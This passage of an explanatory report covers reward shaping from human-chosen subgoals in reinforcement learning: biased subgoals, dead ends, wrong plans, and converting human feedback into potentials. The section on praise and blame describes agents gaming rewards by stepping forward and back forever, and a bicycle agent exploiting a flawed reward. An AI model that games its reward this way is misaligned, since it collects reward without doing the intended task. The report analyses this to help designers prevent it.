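| Planning cost with a random walk | 687 |

Betweenness best predicted which subgoals people chose, but calculating it exactly requires the shortest paths between all pairs of places, which participants probably didn't work out. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that require little planning. How people estimate it is an open question.

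The link between the subgoals people named and the routes they took was weaker. When a trip had several shortest paths, participants took one through the subgoal they later named 75.4 percent of the time, against 70.5 percent expected by chance. The instructions also suggested setting subgoals. The study is therefore better evidence of which subgoals people name than of how much they rely on them, but a designer collecting subgoals mainly needs to know which ones people name.

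Okudo and Yamada's participants, who could see the whole map, showed a similar tendency. In four-rooms, five of the ten participants marked a hallway. Almost all the subgoals were in the two rooms on the right, and Okudo and Yamada infer that many participants thought the shortest path went right and then down. In pinball, participants tended to mark gaps between obstacles and branch points, where the ball has to change direction.

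Ten people and one layout are too few to show how common such a preference is, and the request for exactly two subgoals may also have influenced the participants' choices. But if most people favour one side of a map, their subgoals will give an agent almost no help on the other side, however many people the designer asks.

### Why planners and learners need different subgoals

Correa and colleagues give an example of how a subgoal can help one kind of search and hinder another. On a small open grid, they placed a subgoal halfway between the start and the goal. This reduced the work for breadth-first search and iterative deepening, because two short searches take less computation than one long one. It increased the work for a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal and then has to go back to it.

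An agent that has not yet found any reward moves much like a random walk. In the table, the account based on random-walk search predicted people's choices worst. People therefore seem to choose subgoals that suit a planner with a map, which an untrained agent doesn't have.

With a potential, the agent can reach the goal without visiting the subgoals, so poorly chosen ones do less harm than in this example. But the agent must first find a subgoal by chance. In a straight corridor of 20 steps with a wall behind the start, an agent moving at random needs about 400 moves on average to reach the end but only about 100 to reach the middle, so a subgoal in the middle gives it a first reward much sooner. In a large open room, the agent could pass close to a subgoal many times without touching it.

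People may also choose places that are useful in general, even when the agent has only one trip to learn. The betweenness scores in the study were averaged over every start and goal, yet they predicted people's answers about particular trips. Someone who walks through the building every day might mark the two doorways because most trips use them, without noticing that this trip has a shorter route.

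Another mismatch arises when a stage is easy for a person but hard for a robot. No participant in the pick-and-place study named a stage between the grasp and the target position. A person who has picked up a box can simply carry it, so there seems to be no stage to name. The robot still has to learn that movement, but the subgoals give it no guidance.

*Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like subgoal preferences also emerge in neural networks learning to traverse graphs. Human subgoals may therefore suit some learners, particularly those that need to make many different trips, better than others.

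### What a dead end costs

Solway and colleagues simulated the effect of good and bad subgoals in a grid of rooms. Compared with an agent that had no routines, an agent given routines for walking to the doorways found the shortest path much sooner, and one given routines for walking into corners learned much more slowly. These routines were options rather than potentials, but a potential can also draw an agent into a corner.

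Suppose the building has a storeroom that shares a wall with the exit but has no door to it. People who judge progress by straight-line distance will rate the storeroom too highly. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential built from their ratings has the same effect on a table-based learner as setting the storeroom's initial values too high.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a fixed, correct target, an entry's error halves in about 69 updates, however large it was at first.

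The target is rarely fixed, however. At the entrance to the storeroom, the learner updates its estimate from the estimate one step further in, which is also too high. The error has to disappear from the far end first. If every entry starts with the same error and the agent walks to the back each time, the entrance takes this long to lose half its error:

| Length of the dead end | Visits until half the error remains at the entrance |
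|---|---|
| 1 step | 69 |
| 2 steps | 168 |
| 5 steps | About 470 |
| 10 steps | About 970 |

These figures ignore discounting and assume that the last step in has a correct target from the beginning. A method that updates many earlier steps at once would need fewer visits. But for a learner that updates one step at a time, the number of visits needed to correct a shared mistake depends on the size of the overrated area as well as how much people overrate it.

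### Experiments with wrong plans

A plan based on a false belief can create such a dead end. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) reused Grzes and Kudenko's maze of flags and gave the agent plans that included nonexistent flags.

Their small example has one real flag in room A and an imaginary one in room C. The plan sends the agent through two halls to room C, and every later step requires the imaginary flag. The agent therefore reaches its highest possible potential in room C. It loses potential when it walks back through the halls and gains none when it picks up the real flag.

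In the main experiments, the plans contained one, two or three imaginary flags. Agents that kept the wrong plan performed below the optimum throughout 50,000 episodes. Agents that used a method for revising the plan matched those with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes. Tests with up to eight imaginary flags gave similar results.

The revision works as follows:

1. The agent tracks how often it succeeds in finding each flag in the plan.
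2. If this score falls below 0.3, the agent searches the room where the flag should be, trying every available move in every cell.
3. If it finds the flag, it resets the score. Otherwise, it deletes the flag from its knowledge.
4. A planner produces a new plan from the corrected knowledge.

The search requires a simulator because the agent jumps back to earlier positions instead of walking back to them. Efthymiadis and colleagues counted each jump as a step to keep the comparison fair. In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko apply the idea to knowledge expressed as a simplified decision process.

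The agents without revision failed even though the potential was zero at the end of each episode, as the invariance theorem requires. Slow learning may not be the only reason. When the agent is off the plan, its potential depends on the last plan step it reached, but the learner's state includes only its position and the flags it has collected. This missing information can distort the learner's estimates, as a hidden count of subgoals can.

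Wrong plans don't always need revision. In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) left them unchanged and altered the shape of the potential instead. They compared the usual potential, which rises by the same amount at each plan step, with one that is multiplied by 32 at each step. Both are zero when an episode ends and stay within the limit set by the goal reward.

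To compare them, they worked out how long an agent can search for the next subgoal before the small penalties cancel the reward for the last one. If the potential has just risen from Φ₁ to Φ₂, the number of steps is

n = ln(Φ₁/Φ₂)/ln γ − 1

With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives the following whole numbers of steps:

| Plan step just reached | Equal rises | Multiplying by 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 67 | 343 |
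| 6th | 17 | 343 |
| 16th | 5 | 343 |

Useless steps early in a plan therefore send the agent on a detour. If the potential rises by the same amount at each step, they also leave the agent less time to find the useful steps that follow.

In one experiment, an agent doing a household task had to collect keys, unlock two doors, recharge and reach a goal. The plan didn't specify which key opened which door. With either the equal-rise or the exponential potential, the agent solved the task reliably by the end of training, while only 40 percent of runs without shaping succeeded. The researchers then added ten useless steps leading to a key that opened nothing. The agent never succeeded in 500,000 training steps with equal rises, but with the exponential potential it learned to ignore the extra steps and outperformed every other method tested.

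In a crafting task modelled on Minecraft, the plan told the agent to collect four pieces of wood before using any, although it could carry only one. Agents trained with the exponential potential solved the task reliably in all ten runs after 150,000 steps. With a potential that rose by equal amounts, one run succeeded near the end of training, but not reliably. Agents without shaping never succeeded.

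Müller and colleagues conclude that their method works with many kinds of incomplete and incorrect knowledge. Their results support this for agents with a table of values, but the first rewards in a long plan are extremely small. With 16 steps and a factor of 32, the first step has a potential of about 3 × 10⁻²³ times the goal reward. An agent that picks the highest entry in its table can act on a difference this small, but it would hardly affect a neural network or an agent that chooses actions by Boltzmann probabilities. A smaller factor would help, and the researchers found that the choice of factor made little difference as long as it exceeded 1/γ.

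The experimenters also invented the errors. Real mistakes may be harder to detect than an imaginary flag, because people usually choose subgoals that exist and that the agent can reach.

### Praise for progress, too little blame for retreat

People show a different bias when they respond to an agent's actions instead of marking states. They tend to reward progress more than they punish retreat. Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, warned that an agent can then collect praise by going in a loop. The bicycle agent exploited the same fault in a reward that its designers had written.

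Suppose a trainer in the building gives a reward of 0.2 for every step toward the exit. The table compares walking straight out by the shorter route with stepping forward and back forever. The totals include the task reward and use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Feedback | Walking to the exit | Forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 for each step back | 4.31 | 5.08 |
| −0.2 for each step back | 4.31 | 0.10 |
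| Potential, zero at the start and exit | 0.83 | 0 |

If the trainer gives half as much blame as praise, the agent does better by never leaving the loop. Equal blame removes almost all the gain from looping, but the trainer would have to punish every retreat consistently, which a potential does automatically.

The bias may come from how trainers use feedback rather than from carelessness. *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho et al., 2019) used three sets of experiments to test whether people give feedback as a reward for the learner to maximise or as a signal of what they want it to do. The results strongly favoured the second explanation. A trainer who means "yes, that way" can sensibly praise the same correct step twice, but an agent that adds up rewards will count the repetition as extra reward.

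TAMER avoids the loop by predicting the trainer's response to each action and choosing the action with the best prediction, without adding up praise the agent might receive later. This suits feedback that already reflects the trainer's view of the action's later effects, but it makes the agent depend on the trainer's judgement at every step.

### Turning feedback into a potential

It would be convenient to collect ordinary praise and blame and convert them into a potential afterwards. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to do this for any feedback H(s, a) on an action. According to Okudo and Yamada, the method learns values from arbitrary rewards and uses them as potential-based advice, mainly for a teacher who rejects the agent's actions.

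The method trains a second table, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's own. After each step, it moves the entry toward

−H(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

where a' is the agent's next action. The shaping reward is γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). Once Φ has settled, it equals its target on average, so substituting the target for Φ(s, a) gives

γΦ(s', a') + H(s, a) − γΦ(s', a') = H(s, a)

The shaping reward is now the trainer's original feedback, although its form looks safe. An agent that trains on the task reward plus this shaping reward can therefore again gain reward by walking forward and back.

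As with any potential that depends on the action, the learner has to add Φ back to its entries before choosing an action. The original method left out the correction for the current Φ, and Behboudian and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that this omission could change the optimal policy.

Including the correction creates another difficulty, because the feedback eventually stops affecting which action is chosen. Let Q_task be the value of an action for the task and Q_H the total feedback that follows it. The shaped table learns Q_task + Q_H, while Φ settles at −Q_H, so their sum is Q_task. In the experiments, the corrected method did not speed up learning effectively, even with good advice.

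The alternative that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping, keeps the two tables separate. One learns only from the task reward and the other only from the feedback. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q_task(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ is a weight that falls to zero during training. Since Φ is the negative of the total feedback, subtracting it favours actions that the trainer praised. The feedback influences which experiences the agent collects, but never enters its estimates for the task.

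For example, suppose the agent has correct task values of 0.835 for the shorter route and 0.826 for the doorways, and total feedback of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. With ξ at 1, the combined scores are 0.935 and 1.126, so the agent goes through the doorways. It switches to the shorter route once ξ falls below about 0.04. If it hasn't explored the shorter route enough by then, it may still underestimate that route's task value and keep going through the doorways.

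### Reducing the influence of a bad subgoal

Keeping a separate table of values for each subgoal can also limit the harm from individual subgoals. Murata, Abe and Ota (2007) did this and rewarded the agent for achieving each subgoal. According to Okudo and Yamada's summary, the agent chose actions by a weighted sum of these tables and the table for the original task. Lowering the weight on a harmful subgoal's table reduces its influence without changing what the agent has learned about the others. A single counting potential doesn't allow this because it combines all the subgoals.

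Hu and colleagues (2020) let the agent learn how to weight a shaping reward. Their method alternates between improving the policy with the weighted reward and adjusting the weights so the policy earns more task reward. They report that it can use helpful shaping, ignore unhelpful shaping, and sometimes make harmful shaping useful.

This is an appealing way to handle bias because nobody has to identify the mistake. But the weights can improve only when different behaviour earns different amounts of task reward. In the building, every attempt earns zero until the agent first reaches the exit, so until then it can't learn which subgoals to ignore. If people's marks keep it in the storeroom, it may take a long time to reach the exit.

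Changing the weight can also stop the shaping reward from being potential-based. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 0.1, and the program multiplies the shaping reward by 1 when the agent enters and by 0.5 when it leaves. The agent earns 0.099 and then loses 0.05, which leaves a discounted bonus of 0.0495. Discounted to the start of the longer route, this bonus is worth 0.047, more than five times the difference between the two routes.

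The program can avoid this by applying the weight to the potential instead of the shaping reward and following Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. Hu and colleagues don't limit their method to this form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it in general.

Fading the weight on a fixed schedule is simpler than having the agent learn it. If the weight changes only between episodes and the terminal potential is zero, the shaping within each episode is still potential-based. But good subgoals lose their effect too early if the weight fades before the agent reaches the exit, and the agent follows bad subgoals for longer if it fades very slowly.

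A shaping weight that reacts to every failure could keep changing the reward before the agent has adjusted to it, while one that reacts slowly leaves the biased guidance in place. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between how quickly the shaping adapts and how stably the agent learns as unresolved.

The designer can also go back to the people who supplied the subgoals. Following the revision method of Efthymiadis and colleagues, the designer would ask them after the agent has repeatedly failed to achieve a subgoal. That test would miss the storeroom, though, because the agent reaches it easily. A better warning would be that the agent reaches the exit less often, or later, when it passes through a subgoal than when it avoids it.

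Even this comparison needs some attempts that avoid the subgoal, so the agent has to keep exploring. If people's mistake comes from a shared habit, they may repeat it when asked again. Showing them the failed attempts, or asking for a route that avoids their first choice, might be more useful than repeating the question. Müller and colleagues relied on the agent's own learning because repeated human involvement is costly. None of these experiments tested whether a second round of questions would correct people's subgoals.
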